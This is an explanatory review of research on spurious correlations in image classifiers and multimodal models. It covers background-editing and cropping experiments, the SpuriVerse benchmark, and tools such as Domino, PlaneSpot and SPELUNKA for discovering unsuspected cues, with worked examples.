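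Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset, COVAR, that gives a more direct test. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object in 20 different settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track, for a total of 33,000 pictures. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on these pictures than on the originals. The drop was almost zero for a few classes and more than 50 points for three.

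These results allow a rough check of the region-based method. CLIP got about 48% of the edited pictures wrong and about 24% of the originals, so at least half of the errors appeared only after the edit. The method attributed 15.6% of the errors to the background. Either it misses most of the background's effect, as the Samoyed example suggests, or the editing caused errors in some other way.

Both may be true. When 41 people rated how well the editing had preserved the objects, the average was 4.86 out of 5, but a non-specialist might not notice a change in a lizard's scales. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) warns that image generators may handle uncommon combinations poorly, which would be a problem for these tests because they need such combinations. It also found that CLIP's accuracy on a combination of concepts closely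 follows how often the concepts appear together in the training data. An elephant in a living room may therefore be hard both for the generator to draw and for the classifier to recognise.

A control edit can measure the harm that editing itself does. Suppose an investigator has 200 photographs of hirolas beside troughs and uses an editing program to replace each trough with grass. The edit corrects 40 of CLIP's answers and spoils 6, for a net gain of 34. The investigator then uses the same program to replace each trough with a different trough, which corrects 9 answers and spoils 11, for a net loss of 2. If the program does similar harm in both cases, the troughs reduce the number of correct answers by about 36, or 18 percentage points of accuracy. Counting changes in both directions matters because an edit that altered close decisions at random would also correct some answers.

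COVAR also includes the 33,000 pictures at four smaller scales, from two new viewpoints, and after each of five simpler changes, such as a rotation or a flip. The full set has 396,000 pictures. Agarwal and colleagues ran 18 CLIP-style models on it. The results for one, a ViT-L/14 trained on the curated DataComp collection, show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to the cause.

| Change | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors |
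|---|---|---|
| New background only | 62.2% | 15.7% |
| New background, new viewpoint | 30.3% | 17.1% |
| New background, smaller object | 32.6% | 30.2% |

Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as shrinking the object did, but only shrinking the object made background-driven errors much more common. For example, CLIP recognised an elephant by a railway track at normal size, but answered "freight car" after the researchers shrank the elephant within the scene. The method's failure to detect missing cues affects all three rows, so the comparison between them should be more reliable than the shares themselves.

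The largest models still made many such errors. For ViT-bigG, one of the largest, the share was 32.7% with small objects. Some models that split images into smaller patches did better. Of two DataComp models of similar size, the one with patches 16 pixels wide had a share of 30.5%, compared with 50.7% for the one with 32-pixel patches.

The supplement also lists the labels CLIP gave most often for each setting: "bullfrog" for swamps, "Arabian camel" for deserts, and "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car" for railway tracks. Some of the "bullfrog" and "Arabian camel" answers are correct, because bullfrogs and camels are among the 33 classes. Bullet trains and freight cars are not, so those labels are better evidence that the tracks influenced CLIP's answer.

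### Small and off-centre objects

The elephant fits a pattern that Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) studied in ordinary ImageNet classifiers in *Corner Cases*. They first used a program to erase the labelled object from each validation picture and fill the gap, then had a ConvNeXt network classify the result. Its accuracy was high for classes such as volleyball, snorkel and gondola, and low for several dog breeds. Accuracy tended to be higher for classes whose objects are usually small or off-centre, though the correlation was weak. Another dataset, Spurious ImageNet, instead uses real photographs that show a cue without the object.

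Next, they cut out the rectangle around each object, resized it, and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner of a background. The background was either the picture's own, with the object erased, or one from another class. They called the resulting dataset Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. The results below are for the ConvNeXt network, which scores 85.9% on the original pictures.

| Object's share of the picture | Position | Own background | Other background | Loss |
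|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Centre | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 |
| 1/4 | Corner | 76.5% | 60.9% | 15.6 |
| 9/64 | Centre | 74.4% | 50.8% | 23.6 |
| 9/64 | Corner | 70.1% | 46.5% | 23.6 |
| 1/16 | Centre | 59.6% | 20.2% | 39.5 |
| 1/16 | Corner | 50.1% | 15.0% | 35.2 |

Shrinking an object removes detail, which makes the image harder to classify but is not a spurious correlation. The design separates this effect from reliance on the background. The "own background" column shows how much performance drops as the object shrinks in familiar surroundings, about 20 points between the largest and smallest size in the centre. Each row shows the drop from changing the background at a fixed size, and this drop triples as the object shrinks.

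Fatima and colleagues also conclude that models rely more on the background when the object is far from the centre, but their evidence for this is mixed and much weaker than their evidence for the effect of size. They tested five networks at three object sizes. In only 4 of those 15 comparisons did a new background lower accuracy by more percentage points in the corner than in the centre. As a share of the accuracy on the object's own background, however, the loss was greater in the corner in 13 of the 15. The two measures give different results because accuracy is lower in the corner on both backgrounds.

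Some answers counted as wrong may be correct. The program erased only the objects that ImageNet's annotators had marked, so the network may have named something else that was in the background, such as a car behind a small goldfish. As the pasted object shrinks, this problem grows, and the network's reliance on the background also appears to grow.

A variant of the dataset makes it less likely that pasting alone explains the results. It has ten animal classes, nearly all dogs, and its backgrounds come from classes that the network had recognised without the object. When the animal filled the central quarter of the picture, the network scored 83.2% on the animal's own background and 45.4% on the new one. It lost 37.8 points, compared with 12.4 in the main dataset with a rectangle of the same size and position. The two datasets have different classes, but the contents of the background clearly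 matter, in addition to any disturbance from the edges of the rectangle.

Another weakness of the rectangles is that each includes a rim of the object's real surroundings. When the researchers pasted only the object, cut out along its outline, the network's accuracy was lower even on the picture's own background, at 67.8% instead of 79.8% for large objects in the centre. They attributed this to poor outlines for thin objects such as insects. Losing the familiar surroundings would also lower accuracy, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

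### Cropping the object out of its scene

Cropping appears to be the simplest way to remove the surroundings. Volkov and colleagues used the boxes in ReImageNet to cut out 96,051 tight crops and compared accuracy on the crops with accuracy on whole pictures. The crops cover 33% of the original picture on average.

| Model | Whole picture | Largest crop in each picture | All tight crops | Expanded crops |
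|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.4% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant), vision-language | 89.0% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4, multimodal language model | 75.4% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

Across all the tight crops, EVA-02 lost 33.5 points and Gemma 4 lost 15.7. Volkov and colleagues conclude that multimodal language models are much more robust to the loss of context, though Gemma 4 was the only one they tested this way. SigLIP 2 also did better than Gemma 4 on every kind of crop, so a smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean a better score.

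Tightly cropping a small object removes its context, but enlarging the crop also changes how the object looks. The software has to stretch a 60-pixel-wide cup more than sevenfold to fill EVA-02's 448-pixel-wide input, which makes the cup blurry and adds no detail. If EVA-02 then gives a wrong answer, the cause may be the missing table, the blur, or the rarity of such pictures in ImageNet's training data. Elsewhere in the paper, Volkov and colleagues themselves suggest that ImageNet-trained models do badly because they learned from whole pictures and not from small, tight crops.

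The loss is concentrated in the smaller objects. About half the crops are the largest in their picture, so subtracting those gives the remaining crops rough scores of 35% for EVA-02, 50% for Gemma 4 and 61% for SigLIP 2. On the largest crops, which keep more detail, EVA-02 lost 10.8 points and Gemma 4 lost 5.6.

The scoring also changes between whole pictures and crops. Given a whole picture of a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, the model only has to name one of them correctly, but after cropping it has to name all three, each from its own crop. Even a model that ignored context would therefore show part of the drop.

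The expanded crops avoid some of these problems. Volkov and colleagues extended each box outwards until it met another labelled object, and left out boxes that already overlapped. This gave 38,628 crops with exactly one labelled object each, covering 82% of the picture on average. EVA-02's loss fell to 13.6 points and Gemma 4's to 9.6, so the difference between them shrank from about 18 points to 4. But expanding a crop both restores the surroundings and reduces the stretching, so we can't tell from this which of the two mattered.

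An investigator can separate the effect of the surroundings from the effect of blur with two further versions of each picture. Painting everything outside the object grey, without cropping, removes the context but keeps the object's size and sharpness the same. Shrinking the whole picture and enlarging it again blurs the object by a known amount but keeps the context. If the grey version causes the error and the blurred version doesn't, the model was relying on the surroundings. Grey surroundings are also unusual and may cause errors themselves, so a second colour or a plain texture is worth trying.

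### Testing multimodal language models

Multimodal language models answer many kinds of question, so a test of one label and one background covers little of what they do. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* builds a dataset, SpuriVerse, from a model's actual mistakes. The researchers ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing test sets, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the errors that a spurious correlation could explain and to suggest the cue for each. This produced 1,717 candidates. Human annotators checked each one, corrected the suggested cue where necessary, and accepted 194.

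The researchers then tested the 194 cues, which were still only plausible guesses. One such cue is a person holding an umbrella, which leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is shining. For each cue, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched. Three models then answered the question for all 20 pictures. The researchers kept a case if at least one model scored at least 30 points higher on the pictures without the cue.

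This left 124 correlations. Each has the original picture and the ten synthetic pictures that contain the cue, which makes 1,364 questions. Here are the scores of five of the 15 models on these questions and on a comparison set of ordinary questions from the same sources.

| Model | Original pictures | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
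| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is weak evidence of how often it relies on cues, because it had already got all the original pictures wrong. The other models' scores are more informative. They all did worse than random guessing on the original pictures, so they must tend to choose the same wrong option, as they would if they shared a cue. Errors in the answer key would have the same effect, though the annotators' review should have removed most of them.

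Comparing synthetic pictures with and without the cue is the strongest part of the design, but it uses only ten pictures of each kind. A model that was right half the time regardless of the cue would show a 30-point gap by chance in about 13% of cases. Because only one of the three models had to show the gap, that figure could rise to about a third. Some of the 124 correlations may therefore be due to chance, and more pictures for each would have shown which. The table of scores also compares the cue pictures with ordinary questions instead of the matching pictures without the cue. The ordinary questions may be easier, in which case the gaps of 30 to 50 points overstate the effect of the cues.

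The models generally scored above 50% where one thing looked like another, such as a mannequin taken for a person. They scored below 50% on four other types of cue: an accompanying object, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking; a background, such as a lake that led a model to describe a person as wet; the most prominent object in the scene; and a misleading material or texture. Prominent and accompanying objects make up 70% of the set. Only two correlations concern the position of objects, too few for a meaningful score.

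When the researchers warned GPT-4o that the picture might contain spurious features and asked it to describe them before answering, its score on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Its score on ordinary questions fell by about two points. This suggests that GPT-4o could often see the relevant evidence but gave it too little weight. However, the original pictures are ones where its usual answer is wrong, so any instruction that made it reconsider would have raised the score somewhat. The gain on the synthetic pictures, from 42.9% to 58.1%, is smaller and probably closer to the real benefit.

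The newest models in that study, o3 and o4-mini (both from 2025), scored highest of the 15 on the cue pictures. *Causal-HalBench* (2025), which alters the context in pictures to test whether models report objects that aren't there, found no such steady improvement. Nearly all the models it tested were vulnerable, and commercial models did not do significantly better than open ones. Some newer models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, could be markedly more susceptible than older ones, such as LLaVA-NeXT, despite scoring higher on general tests. The researchers attribute this to larger training sets, but the models also differ in design, so this explanation is a guess. A team that replaces its classifier with a newer one should repeat its tests for known cues, even if the new model's overall accuracy is higher.

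## Finding spurious cues that nobody suspected

All of these tests require the investigator to suspect a cue first. An investigator who never thinks of the water trough won't edit it out of the picture, and may attribute the error to dusk or to missing knowledge. Researchers have therefore built tools that search for cues nobody has suspected. Some group a classifier's errors and describe each group in words, some inspect the features inside the network, and others generate pictures until the classifier fails.

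### Grouping errors and describing the groups

If troughs make CLIP mistake hirolas for cows, many of the pictures it gets wrong will show a trough, so their feature vectors should be similar. *Domino* (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) presents a tool based on this idea. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* outlines the tool's three steps.

1. Embed. CLIP, or a similar encoder, converts every validation picture into a vector.
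2. Group. A mixture model, which treats the vectors as coming from several overlapping clouds of points, looks for regions where errors are concentrated.
3. Describe. CLIP also converts phrases into vectors, so Domino can compare phrases with each group of pictures.

For the description, Domino subtracts the average vector of the whole class from the average vector of the group, as Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) explain in *What could go wrong?* A phrase with text vector t then gets the score

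$$\text{score}(t) = t \cdot \big(\bar{v}_{\text{group}} - \bar{v}_{\text{class}}\big)$$

Without the subtraction, "an antelope" would fit every group of hirola pictures. The subtraction removes what the whole class has in common, so a phrase such as "a water trough" can rank first.

Eyuboglu and colleagues, who developed Domino, designed a test with 1,235 groups that they knew in advance. Domino identified only 36% of them, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and it produced a group's exact name in 35% of settings.

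*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which groups pictures in a simpler way. Working on one class at a time, it compresses the classifier's feature vector for each picture to two numbers. It then adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the right label multiplied by a chosen weight. Two pictures are close together if the classifier represents them similarly and is about equally confident in the right label for each. A mixture model groups the points, and PlaneSpot ranks each group by its error rate times its number of errors. A group of 40 pictures with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, so it ranks ahead of a group of 5 with 5 errors, which scores 5, and a group of 200 with 30 errors, which scores 4.5.

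### Inspecting the network's internal features

Grouping errors can't reveal a cue that causes no errors in the available pictures. If every bird feeder in a test set has a hummingbird at it, a network that relies on the feeder will score well. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues found this cue by looking inside a network.

A standard network computes the score of class k by multiplying each number in its feature vector φ(x) by a weight and adding up the results:

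$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Each feature therefore makes a separate contribution, w_kj φ_j(x). An earlier project, Salient ImageNet, took the five features that contribute most to each class on average. Five people then looked at heat maps of where each feature responded and decided by majority vote whether it was responding to the object or to something else. The project found 630 spurious features in 357 classes.

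Neuhaus and colleagues argue that the five features with the highest averages often respond to much the same pictures. For hummingbirds, none of the five responded to the feeder. To see how an average can hide the feeder, suppose the bird contributes 5 points to the score in every training picture, while the feeder contributes 4 points in the 15% of pictures that show one. The averages are 5 for the bird and 0.6 for the feeder, so the feeder ranks low even though it accounts for all the variation between pictures.

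Their method, neural PCA, looks for this variation. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. If ψ(x) is the list of contributions for one class, ψ̄ its average over the class's training pictures, and v_l one of those directions, then the class score is a constant plus the sum of the terms

$$\alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi(x) - \bar{\psi},\, v_l\rangle$$

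The second factor measures how far the picture lies along the direction. Multiplying it by the first factor, the sum of the entries of v_l, converts that distance into points of class score. In the made-up example, the feeder has its own component, which adds 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 points when a feeder is present and subtracts 0.6 when it is not.

For each class, the researchers computed the 128 components with the most variation. For each component, they started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels, within a limit, to maximize α_l. If the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird, but the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably a spurious cue. The method requires an adversarially robust network, one trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise.

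For each class, one researcher reviewed the ten components whose pictures the network was most confident about, using heat maps and the five training pictures that scored highest on each component. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person then checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes. The total is lower than Salient ImageNet's, partly because a cue counted only if it looked strong enough to produce the label by itself.

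The researchers then searched 9 million ordinary photographs for ones that showed a cue without its object. They found photographs of graffiti that four networks all labelled "freight car", and photographs of eucalyptus that all four labelled "koala". ImageNet-1k has no class for bird feeders, so no label is correct for an empty feeder, and "hummingbird" may be the closest one available. Two photographs of bees on a feeder are better evidence, because all four networks labelled them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

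#### The Spurious ImageNet test set

Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet from 100 of these cues, with 75 photographs per cue that show the cue but not the object. The score for hummingbirds is the chance that a random photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a random photograph of the cue without a hummingbird. A score of 1 means the network always ranks the real bird higher, and 0.5 means it can't tell the two apart. The table gives averages over all 100 cues.

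| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | None | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |

The researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks got wrong, and the robust ResNet-50 was one of the four. Its score is therefore too low to compare fairly with the others.

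Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection with over 20,000 categories, helped both designs. This is consistent with Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that pretraining does little against biased training data but expect it to help with extrapolation. These photographs require extrapolation because hardly any ImageNet-1k training picture shows a feeder without a hummingbird. ImageNet-21k also has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. Pretrained networks still relied heavily on the American flag to recognise flagpoles and on storefronts to recognise bookshops.

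### Generating pictures that make a classifier fail

An image collection may contain few or no pictures of an unusual combination. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) made such pictures with the image generator Imagen. They used this approach to search for errors that an ordinary ResNet-50 makes on flies.

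1. Imagen generates pictures from "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and the ResNet-50 classifies them. This gives the normal rate at which it answers "bee".
2. A captioning model, Flamingo, describes the pictures that the classifier labelled "bee". One caption mentions a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background.
3. Imagen generates new pictures from the caption. If the classifier fails more often on these, something in the caption probably matters.
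4. The program tries each sentence of the caption separately, then drops adjectives. "It is on a flower" turns out to be enough.

The researchers picked three classes at random and chose by hand which wrong answer to look for in each.

| Object | Wrong answer | Added words | Rate without them | Rate with them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | the background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 14 times |
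| Fly | Bee | it is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 497 times |
| Crayfish | Chainlink fence | it is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 3,721 times |

The increases are so large mainly because the starting rates are tiny. Even when the fly was on a flower, the classifier labeled only about one generated picture in 140 a "bee". Each rate is also uncertain by nearly half because it depends on only 20 wrong answers. The researchers generated pictures until they had that many, which took 9.1 million pictures in the case of Persian cats. This uncertainty is too small to explain a 497-fold difference.

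It is less certain whether the cues matter for real photographs. Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs per search from Google Images. Searching for "fly on flower" raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from none to two, and searching for "crayfish in net" raised the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" from none to four. With such small samples, chance could easily explain the result for flies and can't be ruled out for crayfish. The evidence from a second generator, DALL·E 2, is stronger for flies. With 30 pictures for each description, "bee" answers rose from none to nine.

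Generated pictures also differ from real ones. The ResNet-50 misclassified 16% of Persian cats in ImageNet's test pictures but only 0.11% of the generated ones, presumably because the generator mostly draws typical cats in clear view. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with about one in 10,000 in nature.

The search can also miss a better explanation. When the researchers themselves tried "it is walking in the snow", the classifier mistook Persian cats for snow leopards five times as often as it did with the green background the program had found. Snow is a rarer setting for a Persian cat, so the generator seldom produces it unless prompted.

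Many of the failures do carry over to other networks. In a larger search, Wiles and colleagues generated 12,332 pictures that the ResNet-50 got wrong. A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of them. Three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k failed on 39% to 53%.

### Finding associations without labels

The grouping methods need a classification task and usually the correct labels. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a tool that needs neither. It searches for features that are unusually common among the pictures that a vision-language model matches most closely to a given word.

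SPELUNKA starts with a set of pictures of one kind of thing, such as faces. A captioning model describes each picture, a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the caption, and a clustering program merges words that mean the same, such as "TV" and "television". The vision-language model then ranks the pictures by how well they match a chosen word. For each extracted item e, SPELUNKA computes

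$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

which is the item's share of the highest-ranked pictures minus its share of the whole set. It reports differences of at least five percentage points whose 95% interval excludes zero. When the researchers ranked faces by the word "good", for example, smiling faces were over-represented at the top for one model, AIMv2.

To use it on the hirola, an investigator could rank a set of images containing only hirolas by the word "cow". If troughs are much more common among the top-ranked images, the model associates them with cows. Including cows in the set would be a mistake, because cows may stand beside troughs more often than hirolas do, and then even a model that recognised cows perfectly would rank more images with troughs near the top.

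Captioning models miss things, but Parent and colleagues show that this need not reverse the result. Suppose the captioner mentions an item in a fraction a of the pictures that contain it and a fraction b of those that don't. The expected difference in mentions between high-ranked and low-ranked pictures is then (a − b) times the true difference in how often the item appears. With a = 60% and b = 10%, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 10. This assumes that the captioner is equally reliable on both groups. If the model being diagnosed ranks sharp close-ups highest, the captioner may mention smiles more often in those pictures just because they are easier to see.

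Small samples limit the guarantee further. For the top 100 of 2,000 pictures, the researchers' formula guarantees the right direction with 95% probability only if the expected difference is above about 15 points. Many of the differences they report are smaller, so the evidence for their direction comes from the calculated intervals instead.

Their tests give some reason to trust the method. They turned half the pictures in a set of television photos grey and ranked the whole set by the word "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was grey, and SPELUNKA identified the link between grey and a low ranking as the strongest association. In another test, 14 of 15 associations found in one set of faces had the same direction in a second set, although three of the 14 were below two points there. The Waterbirds test is weaker evidence, since it shows only that words such as "water" and "forest" appeared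 often in the captions.

Using 16 of its extracted items, SPELUNKA predicts which pictures rank in the top 5% with an average AUROC of 0.93 across six sets of pictures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An adapted version of Domino averages about 0.79. With only two items, however, SPELUNKA scored 0.56 on jewellery and the adapted Domino scored 0.61. A high score also doesn't make an item spurious. "Diamond" may predict a high rank for "jewellery" because diamonds are used in jewellery. SPELUNKA measures only association, so people have to judge whether it is harmful.

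### How often the methods find planted groups

Developers usually test discovery tools on groups they already know about, which makes false alarms hard to count. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing simple pictures of squares, circles and other shapes, and training networks to detect squares. They mislabelled certain groups in the training data, such as pictures with both a square and a circle, so that the networks would fail on them. Because the pictures contained only a few known features, they could check that each network failed on those groups and no others.

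They then ran four tools on 100 such networks and counted a group as found if the tool's suggestions covered at least 80% of it. A suggestion counted only if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to the group. They repeated the test on real photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Tool | Planted groups found, simple shapes | Planted groups found, photographs |
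|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

On the simple shapes, no more than 9% of a tool's suggestions were false alarms. On photographs, even the best tool missed half the planted groups despite the easier thresholds. The researchers couldn't count false alarms there, because the networks may have had weaknesses that nobody planted. All four tools did worse when a network had several planted groups, often because they merged two into one. On photographs, they also had more trouble with narrow groups such as "elephants with people" than with broad ones such as "zebras".

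PlaneSpot's lead should be treated with some caution because its own developers ran the comparison. Planted groups may also differ from natural ones. A network trained on wrong labels for a group fails on nearly every picture in it, while a trough might cause the network to misclassify only one hirola picture in five.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A tool can return a useful group of pictures that still misleads the person looking at it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students. The students saw groups of 20 pictures of objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli, with the errors of a ResNet-18 marked. Some groups came from Domino, some came from PlaneSpot, and some were randomly chosen errors. For each group, they wrote down what kind of picture they thought the network had trouble with.

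The researchers then looked for up to 40 pictures matching each description, including ones the network had got right. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough matching pictures to judge 136 of the 180 descriptions.

For groups from Domino, 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot found more of the planted groups, so the number of planted groups a tool finds is a poor guide to how much it helps people.

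Descriptions that fitted most of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from the two tools. Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a network recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A tool that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, and someone who sees only these failures will conclude that the people cause them.

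Students also interpreted the same group differently. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. They gave three different descriptions for 30%. The students knew about machine learning but weren't experts on what the pictures showed, so a biologist looking at camera-trap errors might do better.

Csurka and colleagues later compared several ways of choosing the sentences. They took a list of candidate sentences and measured a model's performance on the pictures that fitted each one. One model, which labels the parts of street scenes, had trained only on pictures taken in clear daylight. Many groups of pictures it found hard showed fog or rain, and sentences about the weather described those groups well. But the model did not do badly enough on foggy or rainy pictures in general for weather to count as a cause.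 One way of choosing sentences subtracts the nearest group of easy pictures, much as Domino subtracts the class average, and this sometimes removed a correct sentence. The model did fail more at night, but "taken at night" was lost when the nearest easy group also showed night scenes.

### Why a shared feature may not be the cause

Even a correct description of where a classifier fails doesn't show that a spurious correlation caused the failures. The groups that Csurka and colleagues found included night scenes and motion blur, which make a picture difficult, and objects absent from the model's training data. In ImageNet, one group consisted of acoustic guitars confused with banjos and electric guitars, a fine-grained error. Wiles and colleagues' crayfish example is also doubtful. A net in front of a crayfish hides part of it and looks like a chainlink fence, so the network may be classifying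 the wrong object in the picture rather than relying on a spurious cue.

Several features can also occur together. Suppose the hirolas drink mostly at dusk, and a tool returns a group of errors with the description "a water trough". The investigator sorts 400 hirola pictures by lighting and by whether they show a trough, then counts CLIP's correct answers in each group.

| | Dusk | Daylight | Total |
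|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | 72 of 160 (45%) | 35 of 40 (88%) | 107 of 200 (54%) |
| No trough | 20 of 40 (50%) | 144 of 160 (90%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |

CLIP does 28 points worse on hirolas beside troughs. In the same light, the trough makes a difference of only 5 points at dusk and about 3 in daylight, so most of the gap comes from the light. The description was accurate, but removing troughs would correct few answers.

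Having more people review the errors is unlikely to settle such a case, since a panel and a program rarely agreed on which ImageNet errors were spurious. The table helps because it includes pictures outside the discovered group. The small difference that remains can then be tested by editing the pictures to replace the trough.

### Spending a limited labelling budget

Suppose a team has labelled camera-trap pictures and can collect at most 1,000 human judgements, each of one picture. In the following order, the team first uses them to study errors that the classifier already makes, then to look for cues that have not caused any errors yet.

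1. Group the errors in each important class with a tool such as Domino. This uses labels the team already has, and every group consists of errors the classifier really makes. Show ten groups of 20 pictures to two people, who write their descriptions separately. This takes 400 judgements and perhaps an hour of each person's time.
2. Choose the eight descriptions that cover the most errors, and test each on about 40 matching pictures from outside the group. CLIP can rank the collection by similarity to the description, so that people need not search all of it. If two in three of the pictures they look at match, this takes another 480 judgements. An accuracy measured on 40 pictures is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the check will catch only large gaps.
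3. For the descriptions that pass, sort the matching pictures by light, blur and object size, which the team should already have recorded for each error. Use the last 120 judgements to check edited pictures in which the suspected cue has gone.
4. Look for cues that haven't caused errors yet. With CLIP, SPELUNKA can search a set of pictures from one class without further labels. For a network with fixed outputs, inspecting components takes about 45 seconds per class, but the team also needs a robust network trained on the same classes, which may cost far more than the inspection.
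5. Generate pictures last, for combinations that the collection lacks. Captioning and classifying them needs no human labels, but the team should confirm any failure on real photographs, which it will have to find or take.

A team about to move its cameras to a new region has a reason to do the fourth step earlier. If troughs always appear with cows at the old locations, using them as a cue for cows causes no errors there, but it may cause many where hirolas drink from troughs.

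## Recognising errors caused by difficult images

Some of the image groups that discovery tools returned, such as night scenes and blurred pictures, were simply hard to read. Without a clearer view of the same object to test this, the investigator has to judge from a single picture how much evidence it contains about the object.

### Three sources of difficulty

An image may lack the details that identify an object because the object is dark, blurred, partly hidden or very small. At dusk, for example, the camera may not have recorded the hirola's horns at all.

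The evidence in an image may also fit two labels. Volkov and colleagues describe two ImageNet photographs of white cream on skin. In one, stripes on the face and a festival-like background suggest body paint. In the other, a bikini, a sun hat and a beach suggest sunscreen. Either label could apply to either picture, so the annotators could only make an educated guess from the surroundings. A classifier that used the beach to predict "sunscreen" would be relying on the same evidence, so using the background isn't always a fault.

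Or the picture may be perfectly clear and show a non-prototypical example, such as the odd-looking stove that a model took for a hamper.

The difference between training and a better picture comes down to a ceiling on accuracy. Let p(c | x) be the share of pictures looking exactly like x whose correct label is c. The best any classifier can do is to give the most common label each time, which makes its accuracy

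$$A^{*} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x)\Big]$$

If 70% of the pictures that show only a dim antelope shape are of hirolas and 30% are of impalas, no classifier can average more than 70% accuracy on them. More training data can bring a model closer to that limit, but raising the limit requires a better picture or other information, such as the location.

| Source of difficulty | What more training data can do | What a better picture can do |
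|---|---|---|
| Lost evidence | Teach the model to use the details that remain | Restore the missing details |
| Two labels fit | Teach the model which label is more common in such scenes | Help if it shows something that separates the labels |
| Non-prototypical example | Teach the model the unusual forms | Little, unless the pose or angle is the unusual part |

The model may also receive less detail than the photograph contains. Suppose an animal is 200 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels wide before classifying it, the animal ends up about 11 pixels wide. Cropping the photograph around the animal before shrinking it would keep the lost detail.

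### Asking people under time limits

People can often tell whether a picture contains enough evidence, and the time they need is a rough measure of its difficulty. *How hard can it be?* (2017) estimated the difficulty of 11,540 pictures by timing people as they decided whether a given kind of object was present.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, controlled the viewing time instead. They used pictures of 50 kinds of household object, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a test set that people photographed in their own homes. They cropped each picture around the object and showed it to participants, each time for one of six durations from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds. A patterned image followed immediately, to stop participants from processing the picture further. Participants then chose from the 50 names, with no time limit. A picture's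 minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half the participants recognised the object.

The online experiment produced about 200,000 judgements of 4,771 pictures. By this measure, just under 90% of a model's score on either dataset comes from easy pictures. The harder ones had more difficult lighting, more obstructions or less typical objects. In a smaller laboratory experiment with 12 people and 200 pictures, nearly all the objects were recognisable in 10 seconds. Most models of the time did much worse on the hard pictures than on the easy ones, so they often failed to use evidence that was in the pictures.

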